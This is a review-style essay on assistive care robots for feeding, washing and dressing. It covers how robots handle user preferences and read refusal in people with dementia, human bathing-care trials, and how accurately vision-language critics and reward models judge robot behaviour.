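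On its own, the robot delivered at least 80% of the bites in six of the ten meals and picked up at least 80% in five. Earlier research suggested that picking up 80% of bites is enough for practical use, so half the meals would have missed that threshold without his help. That is a strong reason to keep manual control, at least until robots become much more reliable. He said the meals might take three times as long, but he wouldn't be frustrated while eating.

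But he didn't want to control everything. When the researchers discussed letting him describe the obstacles around him to the robot, he told them to "totally automate that". Controlling the robot also takes attention. He could eat while watching television but not while working, because he had to look at the robot and couldn't dictate while chewing. On rushed mornings his caregivers had no time to set the robot up, so they fed him themselves. He thought it would be reasonable for them to do the same whenever the setup took too long.

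### Asking for a change in ordinary words

A settings menu offers only the options its designers thought of, and the diner has to find the right one. FEAST, the robot that Jenamani and colleagues built at Cornell University, lets her say or type what she wants instead. It can also hold a cup with a straw or a soft cloth for wiping her mouth.

Its actions are behaviour trees, which are readable programs that set out the robot's steps and the conditions for each one. They are often drawn as diagrams. The tree for picking up a bite has three settings the diner can change: the speed (low, medium or high), how long the robot waits before continuing on its own (5 to 100 seconds), and whether it asks for confirmation first. If she says "The robot is too slow right now", the software handles the request in three stages.

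1. A language model, GPT-4o, receives the request and the behaviour trees, and proposes specific edits. Ordinary software checks that every step and setting it names exists. If one doesn't, the model tries again, up to three times.
2. A second check compares the edits with a list of what is allowed. New values must fall within fixed ranges. The only steps the model can add are a pause, a wait for a gesture, and a retreat of the arm, and the arm may retreat only from positions that the researchers have tested.
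3. A language model tells the diner in plain words what has changed, or that the change failed.

The language model can misinterpret her requests, but it can't produce a new way of moving a fork towards her face. If the designers chose the ranges well, the worst result of a misinterpretation should be a setting she dislikes. The robot also has protections that requests don't affect, including a fork holder that breaks under too much force and an emergency stop button for the diner.

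Diners can also create their own signals. The diner names and describes a gesture, then records a few examples of making it and not making it while the robot holds its empty gripper near her mouth. A language model then writes a short program that recognises the gesture from her head movements. She sees how accurate the program is and can test it before any food is involved.

By the researchers' own count, FEAST can handle 36 of the 46 types of request from their interviews, compared with 17 for the Washington robot. They used those interviews to design FEAST, so the comparison favours it, but the difference is large.

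### Six meals for two people

Jenamani and colleagues tested FEAST at home with their two co-designers, a woman with multiple sclerosis and a man with a spinal cord injury. Each had one practice meal and then three test meals, one without distractions, one in front of the television and one with other people. One of the six test meals was only a protein shake. Over the other five, the robot picked up food on 106 of 122 attempts and delivered 70 of 76 bites.

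The two asked for different things. The woman wanted the robot to dip her strawberries deeper into the whipped cream. When she ate with a companion, the arm stood between them, so she had it retreat after every bite. The man's companion sat opposite him, and he sometimes forgot the robot was there. But opening his mouth to talk could have brought the fork in, so he created a new signal that required him to hold his mouth open. The woman kept the standard signal because the robot responded only when she opened her mouth very wide.

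The language model did make mistakes. When the woman asked to use a button to finish taking a sip, it switched the fork and the wiping cloth to the button as well. She saw this in the summary, and after several more questions and requests she got the arrangement she wanted. A newer model would probably have made the right change the first time. The summary is still worth keeping, because without it she might have discovered the mistake when the fork was at her mouth. The researchers point out that the model's explanations can also be wrong.

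Some of her wishes didn't fit the settings. She wanted plenty of ranch dressing on her potato wedges and less on her chicken, but FEAST had one dipping setting for everything, so she had to keep changing it between bites. At the social meal she set the robot to wait 100 seconds before continuing, then ended up watching the countdown while trying to follow the conversation. She said she would choose a much longer wait next time, but she won't be able to if that timer has the same 100-second maximum as the one for picking up a bite. Waiting longer with an empty fork harms nobody, so designers should keep limits that protect the diner separate from limits that merely simplify the software.

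Both diners said the robot gave them more control and independence than their professional caregivers did, and the man found it easier to tell the robot what he wanted. But they had been working with the researchers for about two years, and someone new to the robot might find it harder. Researchers stepped in 18 times over the six meals, mostly because of network and hardware faults, and answered 20 questions. An occupational therapist who was new to FEAST also made up ten situations, adjusted the robot for each, and preferred the adjusted version every time. This can't show how a care recipient would manage alone.

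### Reading the cues instead

Even a well-adjusted robot can be tiresome if the diner has to signal for every bite. Ondras, Anwar and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Commensality*, argued that signaling is awkward in company and difficult for people with cognitive disabilities. Their robot used cameras and microphones in the middle of the table to predict when to feed someone. It needed that setup and two other diners, so it wouldn't have suited someone eating alone in bed.

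Padmanabha, Jenamani and colleagues (2025), in *WAFFLE*, moved the sensors onto the diner. A motion sensor on a pair of glasses picks up chewing and head movements, and a microphone against the throat picks up swallowing and speech but not the sounds of the room. Twice a second, a small neural network uses the last second of these signals to predict how long it will be until the next bite. The robot then follows a simple rule:

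move if the predicted time ≤ the threshold; otherwise stop

The diner sets the threshold on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means six seconds. If the network predicts seven seconds, a robot at level 3 stays still, but a higher threshold could let it come forward. If the diner starts talking when the fork is halfway to her mouth, the prediction should rise and the robot should stop.

The network learned from 14 people without motor impairments. Its predictions are not very accurate. They were off by 2.8 seconds on average, compared with 3.3 seconds for always guessing the average time. The researchers also compared the robot's decisions to move or stop with those of people who had controlled it with a button. With the best threshold for each person, the decisions matched 70% of the time. A robot that always moved would have matched 40% of the time, so one that never moved would have matched about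 60%. Still, poor predictions matter less than they might seem to, because the network makes a new one half a second later and people accept a range of timings.

Diners' opinions of the timing are a better test. Fifteen people without impairments, whose average age was 22, sat strapped into a wheelchair to restrict their movement. They compared a robot that used the sensors to time bites with one that waited for them to open their mouths and one that fed them every 45 seconds. The table shows how many approved of each.

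| Method | Timing appropriate, alone | Exactly the right time, alone | Timing appropriate, in company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wearable sensors | 15 | 13 | 13 |
| Opening the mouth | 15 | 9 | 11 |
| Every 45 seconds | 8 | 0 | 13 |

Thirteen of the 15 ranked the sensors first overall. When eating with others, though, they rated the timer as highly as the sensors on appropriateness. Some liked knowing when the next bite would come, while one complained that the sensor-driven robot was smothering them with food when they wanted to talk. The threshold was fixed at 3 for everyone in this study, so that person couldn't make the robot hold back.

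Two people with motor impairments then tried the sensors at home and did set their own thresholds. The man chose 1, the most cautious level, and the woman chose 5, the most assertive, so a single fixed level would have been wrong for at least one of them. Both enjoyed the experience, and the woman thought the timing was far better than her caregivers'. Each ate only six pieces of fruit alone and six in company. Both had also used FEAST in an earlier study, and their conditions match those of the two people who tested it at home. They are almost certainly the same people, so the home evidence for the two systems probably comes from one man and one woman.

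Prediction and manual control can work together. Sensors could have spared the man in the Washington study some button presses, and manual control would have let him recover when the sensors failed. It makes sense to let the robot act on its predictions when a wrong guess means only a short wait, and to let the diner overrule it at any time.

### Feeling in control without giving commands

In *Control Without Control*, Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues (2026) tried to explain why people felt in control of a robot they weren't commanding. They drew on what participants had said about WAFFLE and a second feeding robot, CRAFTT. CRAFTT monitors the diner's face, head and gaze for signs of discomfort, and adjusts how fast it approaches and how far away it stops. Twenty-six people without impairments had compared CRAFTT with a robot that didn't adapt.

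Most of the relevant comments linked control to the robot's responsiveness. People felt in charge when it waited while they chewed, or moved more slowly when they seemed uneasy, even if they couldn't say how it worked. They also wanted opposite things from CRAFTT. One person liked that it was faster and another that it was slower, and one liked that it came closer while another liked that it stopped further away.

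The feeling faded when the robot misread them. One person had to keep watch because WAFFLE sometimes didn't detect that they were still chewing, and some thought they had to sit unnaturally still. A few preferred opening their mouths because it was a clear, deliberate signal. One of them said that to delay the sensor-driven robot, they had to come up with something to do.

For Gupta and colleagues, people have a sense of control when they believe their behaviour influences the robot. But people can misjudge how much influence they have. One participant felt able to stop CRAFTT by reacting to it, but by the researchers' description, reactions changed its speed and final distance. A diner who relied on a grimace to stop the fork might find that it only slowed down. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a robot like this could also have an explicit safety override, which seems essential for anything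 that enters the mouth. Only two of the 43 people whose comments they drew on had motor impairments, and someone who can't push the arm away may need a reliable way to stop it.

### Needs, not diagnoses

Restaurants add strangers, noise and shared dishes. In *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service*, Kashyap, Morkute and Alves-Oliveira (2026) asked six people with disabilities to imagine a robot helping them eat out. Four needed help with the whole meal and two with parts of it, such as cutting food. The participants described scenes aloud, and an image generator turned their descriptions into storyboards. Nobody ate with a robot, so the study shows what people hope for but not what they would tolerate in practice.

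They wanted several ways to give commands, because a person who can press buttons on a good day may need more help when tired. But they wanted the robot to communicate very little. One suggested just a beep, and another imagined red, yellow and green lights that would show what the robot was about to do. The man in the FEAST study couldn't check the screen when a tool was at his mouth. A light before each movement could help with that, provided he could see it.

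The participants also saw the robot as an extension of their own bodies. It could lift a glass for a toast, but only when they told it to. They disagreed about whether the robot should have a personality. One participant suggested that an aide who knew the diner well could correct the robot when it misunderstood. This would help in a noisy restaurant but could also let the aide overrule the diner.

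They agreed that the robot should learn about them, and one proposed a "teaching mode" for showing it their preferences. But they did not want it to learn about their disabilities. One said this outright, and another said it should learn things such as what size to cut the pieces. The occupational therapists who reviewed Shankar and colleagues' system instead wanted the diagnosis to shape the robot's first settings.

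In many cases the robot doesn't need the diagnosis. For the person with the tracheostomy, it can store an instruction to feed slowly without the medical reason. This keeps private information out of a machine that may sit on a restaurant table. But someone then has to tell the robot about each need, including any difficulty with swallowing, which can make the wrong food dangerous. The robot could also infer more than the diner has told it. One participant said his friends could tell he was tired when his hand began to shake, and he expected the robot to check on him too. It could offer help with the next bite without recording why his hand shook.

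## Washing and dressing: reading refusal and changing course

Refusing a wash is harder than turning away from a bite of food, because a person may already be undressed and wet when she realises she doesn't want to be washed. Many people who need help with washing and dressing have dementia and can't explain what is wrong, so their caregivers have to work it out from how they move.

### Reading the body

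Care refusal means any words or movements by which a person declines help. Researchers can score it with a checklist of 13 behaviours, including turning away, pushing, gripping an object, drawing in the arms or legs, clenching the mouth and saying no. Backhouse, Jeon and colleagues (2024), in *Nurturing Attentiveness*, applied this checklist to three hours of film in which caregivers helped 14 people with advanced dementia with tasks such as cleaning their teeth, shaving and dressing. They found refusals in 32% of the film's five-minute sections, though in 66% of sections people mostly took an active part in their own care. They did not film bathing or using the toilet, and caregivers chose activities they thought the person wouldn't mind having filmed, so people may well refuse baths more often than they refused the care in this study.

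Even a relative can find a refusal hard to read. In one film, a relative tried to get a woman to brush her teeth. The woman let go of the toothbrush twice and said "I don't want to" twice, but she also opened her mouth and said "let's plonk it round and around", which sounded like agreement. Her relative kept trying until the woman shouted at her and, after two minutes, walked out with her teeth uncleaned. Backhouse and colleagues think the relative's persistence may have caused the mixed signals.

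A refusal shows that something is wrong, but not what. For *How do family carers and care-home staff manage refusals* (2022), Backhouse, Jeon and colleagues interviewed 12 care workers and 20 relatives about how they responded. They often changed when they gave care. One care worker described a man in wet clothes who would have fought anyone who tried to change him. Staff left him wet, although it upset them, and he later let them help. A daughter noticed that her mother woke from a deep evening sleep not knowing where she was, so she learned to get her ready for bed before she dozed off.

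Others changed the task or the people doing it. One care worker used a cloth to wash a woman who disliked showers, and thought she could probably check the woman over better that way. When two workers helped a man to stand, only one spoke, because he couldn't cope with two sets of instructions. If a resident refused one worker, a colleague the resident knew well might succeed. Sometimes caregivers did less. A family told staff to let a man grow a beard rather than distress him with shaving, and a wife let her husband keep his pyjamas on.

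A caregiver who does this well runs small tests. If a woman stiffens when the cloth touches her, the caregiver can warm the water and try again. If she relaxes, the cold was probably the reason. If she stiffens again, she may be in pain, or she may not want a wash today. A change in her mood while the water was warming could mislead the caregiver, but after a few weeks the caregiver will have a fair idea of what she minds.

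Some relatives carry on after the person refuses. One daughter described cutting her mother's nails as fast as she could while her mother told her no and complained that it hurt. Only a few relatives in the interviews reported carrying on like this, but people who do it often were unlikely to volunteer for the study.

### Two gentler ways to wash

Bathing Without a Battle, an American training programme, teaches care workers to make such changes deliberately. Its creators were nurse-researchers who objected to staff washing people with dementia against their will, often in cold and frightening shower rooms. After ten years of research, they released a training video in 2003 and sent it to more than 15,000 nursing homes.

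One of its methods is the person-centred shower, in which the care worker keeps the shower but fits it to the resident's comfort and preferences. Southern Health, a Canadian health authority, gives its staff advice in the same spirit: pad the shower chair, rest the person's feet on a stool, and keep her covered with a bath blanket. The other method, the towel bath, takes place in bed. Bathing Without Battle's *Bathing Techniques* sets out the steps:

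1. The care worker soaks a large towel, a smaller one and some washcloths in warm water with no-rinse soap, inside a plastic bag that holds the heat.
2. She undresses the person under a cover, then unfolds the large towel over her as the cover comes off, so that she stays warm and out of view.
3. She massages the person clean through the towel, starting with whichever part of the body bothers her least.
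4. She washes the back with the smaller towel, and the face and genitals with washcloths. The person can wash her own face if she likes.
5. Nobody has to rinse or dry her. She can lie under a dry blanket and dress later.

The programme also describes more unusual arrangements. Mr. Simmons hated washing but could put up with it briefly, so his family divided his body into seven parts and washed one each day. Mrs. Harrington fought both showers and bed baths, so her care worker washed her while she sat on the toilet.

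In early studies, researchers compared more than 500 filmed baths from before and after staff adopted the new methods. According to the Commonwealth Fund, an American foundation, aggressive behaviour towards caregivers fell by 56%. But a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as staff getting to know the residents.

In a randomised trial published in 2004, Philip Sloane and colleagues tested two ways of bathing nursing home residents who became agitated during bathing. The trial involved 73 residents and 37 care workers at nine homes in Oregon and six in North Carolina. One group had person-centred showers, another had towel baths, and a control group had their usual care. Gozalo, Prakash and colleagues report in *Effect of the Bathing Without a Battle Training Intervention* that aggressive behaviour fell by 53% with the shower, 60% with the towel bath and 7% in the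 control group.

Percentages like these can hide how small and uncertain the differences are. *Dementia* (2017), by NICE, the body that writes clinical guidance for England, compares each method directly with usual care. Each group had only 24 or 25 residents, and the ranges in brackets show the resulting uncertainty.

| Compared with usual care | Person-centred shower | Towel bath |
|---|---|---|
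| Aggressive acts per 15 minutes | 0.94 fewer (0.13 to 1.75 fewer) | 1.08 fewer (0.30 to 1.86 fewer) |
| Hitting, biting, kicking, throwing or spitting per 15 minutes | 0.33 fewer (0.73 fewer to 0.07 more) | 0.16 fewer (0.48 fewer to 0.16 more) |
| Share of bath time with any agitation or aggression | 8.9 points lower (23.4 lower to 5.6 higher) | 11.2 points lower (23.9 lower to 1.5 higher) |
| Average discomfort score | 0.31 lower (0.08 to 0.54 lower) | 0.56 lower (0.29 to 0.83 lower) |

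Residents were clearly less aggressive and less uncomfortable with either method. Most of the drop in aggression was in grabbing and attempted blows, and the effect on actual hitting and biting could have been due to chance. NICE rated the evidence on total aggressive acts and discomfort as moderate in quality and the rest of this table as low, partly because it had no information about who dropped out.

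Gozalo and colleagues then tested whether the programme would work without its inventors present. They recruited six nursing homes in New York State and 240 residents with dementia. A few staff from each home took a two-day course and trained their colleagues. Three homes, chosen at random, did this training after the first round of observations, and the other three did it after the second. Observers noted every 30 seconds whether the resident was hitting, grabbing, swearing, yelling, protesting and so on.

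After the training, showers fell from 69% of baths to 57%, and washes in bed rose from 11% to 28%. With the gentler methods, the average bath was a minute and a half shorter. Verbal aggression and agitation fell by 17.8%, while physical aggression, which was much rarer, did not change significantly. Of 101 residents with complete medication records, 29 were taking antipsychotic drugs before the training and 20 afterwards.

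The change for an individual resident was modest. Among the 116 residents observed in all three rounds, verbal distress took up 19.7% of bath time before the training and 16.4% after it, a difference of about 16 seconds in an eight-minute bath. The main analysis compared residents with themselves over time, so other changes in the homes could have contributed. Sloane, one of the researchers, had a stake in a company that receives royalties for distributing the training materials.

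Ye, Lin and Lei (2026), in *Person-centered non-pharmacological interventions for agitation in dementia*, found a similar pattern in trials of music, robotic pets and other personalised activities. Verbal agitation fell, but there was no clear effect on physical aggression. Each result came from only two trials, and none of the trials involved bathing.

### Why people accept help

The trials don't show which part of a gentler bath helps. In *How Can We Improve Personal Care Interactions to Reduce Care Refusals*, Backhouse, Killett and colleagues (2025) looked for an explanation in 71 sources, then checked their ideas with 15 people, including care workers and relatives. They concluded that people with dementia are more likely to accept help if they trust the caregiver and feel safe, and that seven other things contribute to this.

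| What helps the person | What a caregiver might do |
|---|---|
| Having a sense of control | Offer a simple choice, announce each step, stop when asked |
| Feeling a connection | Knock, use her name, chat before mentioning the wash |
| Finding the care manageable | Go at her pace, in small steps |
| Working together | Ask for her help, or start a task and let her finish it |
| Being comfortable | Warm the room and the water, treat pain beforehand |
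| Having her needs known and met | Check whether she is hungry or upset, or missing her hearing aid |
| Being engaged | Give short instructions, or sing, or give her something to hold |

Much of this is what any considerate person would do, but some of the advice conflicts. Most of the people interviewed favoured an unhurried pace, but one home-care worker said she had to be quick with people who might wander off, because she might get only one chance to change a pad. As with feeding, one fixed speed won't suit everyone.

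Of the 71 sources, only four were about showering or bathing, and the researchers rated only six high for rigour. Only one of the 15 people they interviewed had dementia. The table is therefore a better guide to what experienced caregivers find useful than to how the people they wash feel.

*What are the factors associated with people with advanced dementia refusing assistance* (Backhouse, Killett and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 130 people with advanced dementia and their caregivers, found fewer refusals among the people with dementia who were more independent. This fits the advice to let people do what they can for themselves, but it is only an association, and people who need less help also have fewer occasions to refuse it.

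The 2025 researchers left out one explanation that the literature did support. Coaxing, firm commands and restraint can make a person comply because she feels she has no choice. Some interviewees would allow firm persuasion as a last resort, since the alternative might be sedation. Others thought it unacceptable or expected it to backfire. Pressure might work once but leave the person less trusting the next time, which matters for any carer, human or robot, who has to wash her again.

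### How to wash, but never whether

Morris, McCloskey and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Clean, Pleasant, Governed*. They went through the transcript of the Bathing Without a Battle video and found that it contrasts bad and good ways of getting people clean, but its makers never question that goal and nobody in the video gets to reject it. A nurse says that residents with dementia "still have the right to make choices and say no" to a bath, then adds that care workers are very good at finding ways to keep them clean. When one resident refuses a bath, a care worker offers her "a wash up" instead, and the narrator praises this as skilful.

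On this view, the programme lets residents choose a towel or a shower, today or tomorrow, with or without singing, but not the most important thing, which is whether to be washed at all. The video shows residents resisting one technique and accepting another, which suggests that the first technique caused the refusal. If staff can always blame a refusal on cold water, clumsy handling or dementia, they never have to consider that the person may not want to be washed.

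Better technique can make the problem harder to see. A resident who screams in a cold shower is obviously suffering, and someone may step in. If a kind care worker talks her into a warm towel bath instead, she looks content, but she may still have been washed after saying no. Morris and colleagues say her pleasure gives staff a "moral alibi". They also object to the habit of treating intact skin as essential while treating a person's control over her own body as negotiable.

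The way researchers measured success supports this objection. The observers in New York counted protesting as agitated behaviour, in the same category as screaming. The programme would therefore have looked worse if a resident calmly and repeatedly told a care worker to stop, and better if the resident gave up objecting. Neither trial's outcomes included the number of baths that staff abandoned because a resident said no, so a programme would get no credit for teaching staff to accept a refusal.

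One of the programme's own success stories is uncomfortable for the same reason. Miss Florence fought her showers until a care worker found that she liked to sing, waited for her to be in a good mood, and washed her whole body while they sang together. Her family then mentioned that she had refused showers and baths for ten years before she moved in. It is unclear from the story whether she was frightened of water and glad of another way to get clean, or whether she had her own view of how often she needed washing and the singing got around it.

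The objection has limits, because Morris and colleagues analysed only the 2003 video, and the programme's website describes a care worker who did stop. Grace had been up all night and smelled of sweat and urine, so her care worker, Margaret, washed what she could under Grace's clothes while chatting about Grace's favourite subjects. When Grace became upset, Margaret left the rest unwashed. Other guidance goes further. The University of Iowa (2023) tells caregivers to ask what purpose a bath would serve and how often that particular person needs one. The 2025 synthesis lists stopping when asked among the ways to build trust, along with leaving and coming back later, though coming back respects a refusal only if the person can still refuse the second time.

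Morris and colleagues also accept that nurses sometimes have to weigh infection or damaged skin against a refusal, but offer no method for deciding which refusals express a real wish. It would help to ask what the person is refusing. She may object to washing now, to washing this way, or to washing as often as the home's timetable requires. Someone who has taken one bath a week for eighty years isn't rejecting hygiene when she turns down an extra shower. The first two objections call for a better time or method. The third is a personal standard, and making the wash more comfortable doesn't address it. Deciding when someone may override a refusal is a separate question, which involves the law as well as the person's health.

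### What poor washing costs

Washing is still necessary. Urine left on the skin can burn it, and dirt can get into wounds. Nguyen, Singh and colleagues (2023) report in *Not as simple as it seems* that American nursing homes have about 3 million healthcare-associated infections a year. Residents are especially vulnerable to infection because many are old and ill and have wounds or medical devices.

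These researchers watched 50 bed baths and 50 showers in eight California nursing homes. Depending on the body part, staff failed to clean it properly in 88% to 100% of cases. They washed most areas without soap or skipped them entirely. They also failed to change dirty cloths in all 50 bed baths and 48 of the 50 showers. Staff knew that someone was watching, so their ordinary practice was probably no better. The study didn't track whether residents became ill, so it can't show whether the poor washing led to infections.

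Refusal was rarely the reason for the failures, so the findings support the people who put cleanliness first less than they seem to. The observers mostly blamed poor training and poor facilities. Eighty-six of the 100 residents complained of being cold, and staff competed for the better shower or bathed people early to get hot water. Staff got an average of 46.5% of the steps wrong when the water was warm enough, compared with 79.9% when it was cold. Overriding more refusals would have done almost nothing for hygiene in these homes. A resident who refused one of these showers would have been turning down a cold shower that probably wouldn't have got her clean.

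The same changes can therefore serve comfort and hygiene, since hot water helps with both. Gentler methods can also be just as thorough. The review *How does washing without water perform compared to the traditional bed bath* covers a study of 450 residents in which staff were more likely to wash the whole body when they used a waterless method. Joanne Rader, co-creator of Bathing Without a Battle, told the trade publication McKnight's that her research on skin cultures found no harm to skin from less frequent, non-traditional bathing. If that is right, a caregiver has plenty of time to wait after many refusals, especially if they can quickly clean the few areas where delay is risky.

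### Robots that wash and dress people

Robots have so far done only parts of this work. *Characterization of a Meso-Scale Wearable Robot for Bathing Assistance* (2022) describes several early systems. One wiped people's arms and legs with a robotic arm that gave way under pressure, and another washed their backs and could follow a moving surface. A third used electrical sensing to track a person's movements as it washed them. Some later work used medical manikins, which can't refuse care. *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (2026) concludes that such systems show robots can complete pieces of a care task. It adds that good scores on general tests of robot handling don't establish that a robot can safely stay in contact with a soft human body.

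*RABBIT* (2024) tested a bed-bathing robot on 12 people. Eleven were young adults without mobility problems, and the researchers lifted their wrists and let their arms drop onto the bed to imitate limited arm control. The twelfth was 45 and had lived with multiple sclerosis for 26 years. Participants rated the robot highly, including for comfort and how much skin it covered. *Manip4Care* (2025) deals with moving a person's arm or leg into position for a wash or a sleeve, which human caregivers do constantly.

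Dressing robots have improved most at coping with movement, which could make earlier machines tangle or pull. In *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (2025), the robot combines a depth camera with force readings from its own arm, so it can adjust while it pulls a sleeve on. Participants made seven kinds of arm movement, then rated the force, their comfort and how well the robot handled their movements. *Dressing in Motion* (2026) trained its robot only on people who kept still, then tested it on people who moved as they liked or in everyday patterns. The robot dressed more of the arm than the alternatives did, and participants found it more comfortable. They also rated how freely they could move.

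This is progress for someone who shifts in her chair or has a tremor, but pulling away is also one of the 13 behaviours on the refusal checklist. Participants in the 2025 study rated statements including "The robot was robust to my arm motion during dressing". A robot that scores well on this keeps getting the sleeve on while the arm moves, so it can also dress a person against her will when she is trying to get her arm out.

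Low force doesn't solve this, for the reason Morris and colleagues give about pleasant baths. A robot can dress an unwilling person gently, and comfort ratings won't show that the person was unwilling. The volunteers had all agreed to let a robot dress them, so they had little reason to refuse, and the studies couldn't show how the robot would respond if they did. The problem is more acute for the limb-moving robot, because when a woman stiffens her arm, its software could treat the stiffness as a load to work around or as a reason to let go.

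None of these systems appears to recognise a refusal as such. *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025), from the University of Sheffield, comes closest. The user puts the garment in the robot's gripper and confirms that she is ready. The robot then pulls the sleeve up in stages, pausing at the wrist, elbow and shoulder and whenever it detects a hazard. The pauses are for updating its path, but they would also be natural moments to ask whether she wants to go on, or to check whether her arm has gone stiff. The system has been tested on only two people, both healthy and from the research group.

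Robots could also learn from recordings of people giving baths, which is the aim of *High Fidelity Capture, Reconstruction, and Transfer of Human Demonstrations for Robot-Assisted Bathing* (2026). The robot's behavior would then depend on who was recorded. A robot that learned from Margaret might stop when someone became upset, while one that learned from the daughter with the nail scissors would speed up. Recordings of cooperative volunteers would contain no refusals to learn from.

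### Stopping without being sure

A robot will often be unsure whether a movement is a refusal. The woman with the toothbrush confused even a relative who knew her well. As with moving someone's belongings, how sure the robot needs to be depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose, for illustration, that stopping needlessly does 1 point of harm, because of the short delay, and carrying on against the person's will does 9. The robot should then stop whenever the chance that she is refusing is above 10%. The threshold would be higher for someone lying in urine, because a delay would harm her more. In general, though, a robot should treat many ambiguous movements as a no, at least until it has asked.

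Stopping can do harm too. A daughter in the 2022 interviews said that undressing her mother again was harder than finishing. Someone whose shower stops halfway may be cold, slippery and covered in soap. Designers can reduce this problem by choosing methods that are easy to interrupt, such as the towel bath. The person stays covered and has no soap to rinse off, so a caregiver can stop at almost any point and leave her warm. Washing one part of the body a day is also easy to interrupt.

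Designers would also have to decide what "stop" means for a machine that is holding on to someone. If a feeding robot freezes at a safe distance, the diner can still turn away, but a dressing robot that freezes while gripping a sleeve leaves the person's arm stuck inside, so the robot also has to let go of the cloth.

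## What a general-purpose critic can and cannot judge

If a dressing robot keeps hold of a sleeve while a woman tries to pull her arm out, most people watching a video would see that something is wrong without knowing anything about her. A behaviour critic is a vision-language model that makes this kind of general judgment automatically. The second model in Shankar and colleagues' system had the much narrower job of checking whether decision trees were well formed.

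### Watching, commenting and trying again

Guan and colleagues built a critic from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, as it stood in January 2024. They connected it to a robot arm in a loop:

1. A language model turns an instruction into a short program, and the arm runs the program while a camera records it.
2. The critic receives the instruction and up to 30 frames from the video. Its prompt asks for any "undesirable, potentially harmful, or risky behaviors" and adds that there may be none.
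3. The critic answers yes or no and lists the faults, for example that the arm moved a cup so fast that water splashed out.
4. If the list is empty, the loop ends. Otherwise the language model reads the list and writes a new program.

In one of five trials, a robot held out the sharp end of a pair of scissors, then turned them around after a single round of criticism. A robot that squashed a piece of bread needed about five rounds to learn a gentle grip. Another, lifting a spoon out of a jar of pasta sauce, didn't always improve. The critic correctly reported that sauce had dripped on the counter, but not that the robot should have let the spoon drip into the jar first, so the robot carried the dripping spoon along a different route. In a larger test on videos, about 69% of the valid criticisms identified the cause of the fault well enough for a robot to act on it.

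The main argument for a critic is that nobody can list every rule in advance. In one test video, a robot picked up a spatula and nudged a pot of eggs towards the edge of the table, and few programmers would think to write a rule against that. Guan and colleagues point out that watching for such things is a lot of mental work for a person, especially one who tires easily. A critic is also useful on a robot's first day in a home, when the robot has no record of what its user likes, because someone just back from hospital shouldn't have to teach it not to spill her orange juice.

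### How many alarms are false

To test the critic, Guan and colleagues collected 175 videos of 51 household tasks. Most show a person operating a hand-held grabber that looks like a robot's gripper, which makes accidents safer to stage. The researchers grouped the videos into 114 test cases, each with two flawed performances and one good performance of the same task. Even the flawed performances completed the instructed task.

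GPT-4V found 69% of the faults that people had listed (its recall), and 62% of its criticisms of flawed videos were correct (its precision). Most of its mistakes came from describing things that hadn't happened, with 116 such errors in 262 criticisms.

The critic did far worse on the good videos, finding fault with 94% of them. When comparing a good video with a flawed one, it chose the good one 96% of the time. But when the researchers paired a good video with its mirror image, it rated them equal in only about 4% of trials. In the rest, it ranked one above the other and justified the ranking with a flaw that wasn't there. A robot trained on such comparisons would learn preferences that nobody holds.

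The effect of these false alarms depends on the base rate, meaning how often the robot actually does a task badly. Suppose it does 100 tasks, 20 of them badly. GPT-4V objected to 93% of the flawed videos and 94% of the good ones, so at those rates its verdicts would look like this:

| | Critic objects | Critic finds nothing wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task done badly | 18.6 | 1.4 | 20 |
| Task done well | 75.1 | 4.9 | 80 |
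| Total | 93.7 | 6.3 | 100 |

Of the 93.7 alarms, 75.1 are false, or about 80%. The robot also did about 80% of all tasks well, so an alarm doesn't help the owner identify which tasks went badly. The 62% precision figure doesn't reflect this problem because it comes only from flawed videos.

Guan and colleagues then had people check whether the events in each criticism had occurred, and told GPT-4V which ones hadn't. Precision rose to 98%, but recall fell to 63% because the model tended to drop a partly wrong criticism instead of correcting it. With this feedback, GPT-4V objected to 78% of the flawed videos and fewer than 2% of the good ones. For the same 100 tasks, it would raise 15.6 correct alarms and 1.4 false ones, so about 8% of its alarms would be false.

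This result shows what a critic could do if it perceived every scene perfectly, which no software could do at the time. Even then, a larger share of its alarms would be false as the robot improved. If the robot did only 2 tasks in 100 badly, slightly more than half of the alarms would be false.

The researchers also gave written descriptions of the flawed videos to GPT-4, the text version of the model, and it correctly explained the fault in 110 of 114 cases. This test was easier because whoever wrote the descriptions had already picked out the important events. Still, the result suggests that the model could judge fairly well what people dislike, and that its main difficulty was detecting it in the videos.

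### What newer critics see

Models' visual perception has improved since then, though perhaps less than one might expect. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 recorded robot attempts from 14 sources, asking only whether each attempt had succeeded. It scored the answers by balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing scores 0.50. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. Cropping its view to the relevant part of the scene added about two points.

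The models did well when they could judge success from where an object moved. They did little better than chance when success depended on contact, such as whether a peg had gone all the way into its hole, and none scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks. This weakness is worrying for care, much of which depends on contact. When a robot washes someone's arm, for example, a camera can't easily show how hard it is pressing the washcloth. Some of the original recordings included force or sound, which might have helped, but FailBench used only the pictures.

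FailBench didn't include the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably score higher. Its robots were all tabletop arms with simple grippers, so its results don't show how well a model would judge a robot that moves around a home.

Navasardyan and colleagues closely examined one model's reasoning and found that it tended to judge the robot successful when the evidence was unclear. GPT-4V had erred in the opposite direction. The prompts may explain part of the difference, since one asked for faults and the other asked whether the robot had succeeded. The choice of model matters too. When Guan and colleagues gave their test to an early version of Gemini, it correctly passed 72% of the good videos but noticed a problem in only 43% of the flawed ones. Designers therefore need to measure both kinds of error again whenever they change the model or the prompt.

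A critic that approves too much can be as harmful as one that complains too much, especially if a robot learns from it. In *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) compared three reward models with human evaluators who had watched real robots. Reward models score a robot's behaviour as it acts, so that the robot can be trained to earn higher scores. On simple tasks where the robot picked something up and placed it elsewhere, the models agreed with the evaluators about which of two performances was better 72% to 77% of the time. On tasks with tools, such as wiping a whiteboard, they agreed 52% to 62% of the time, which is not much better than chance.

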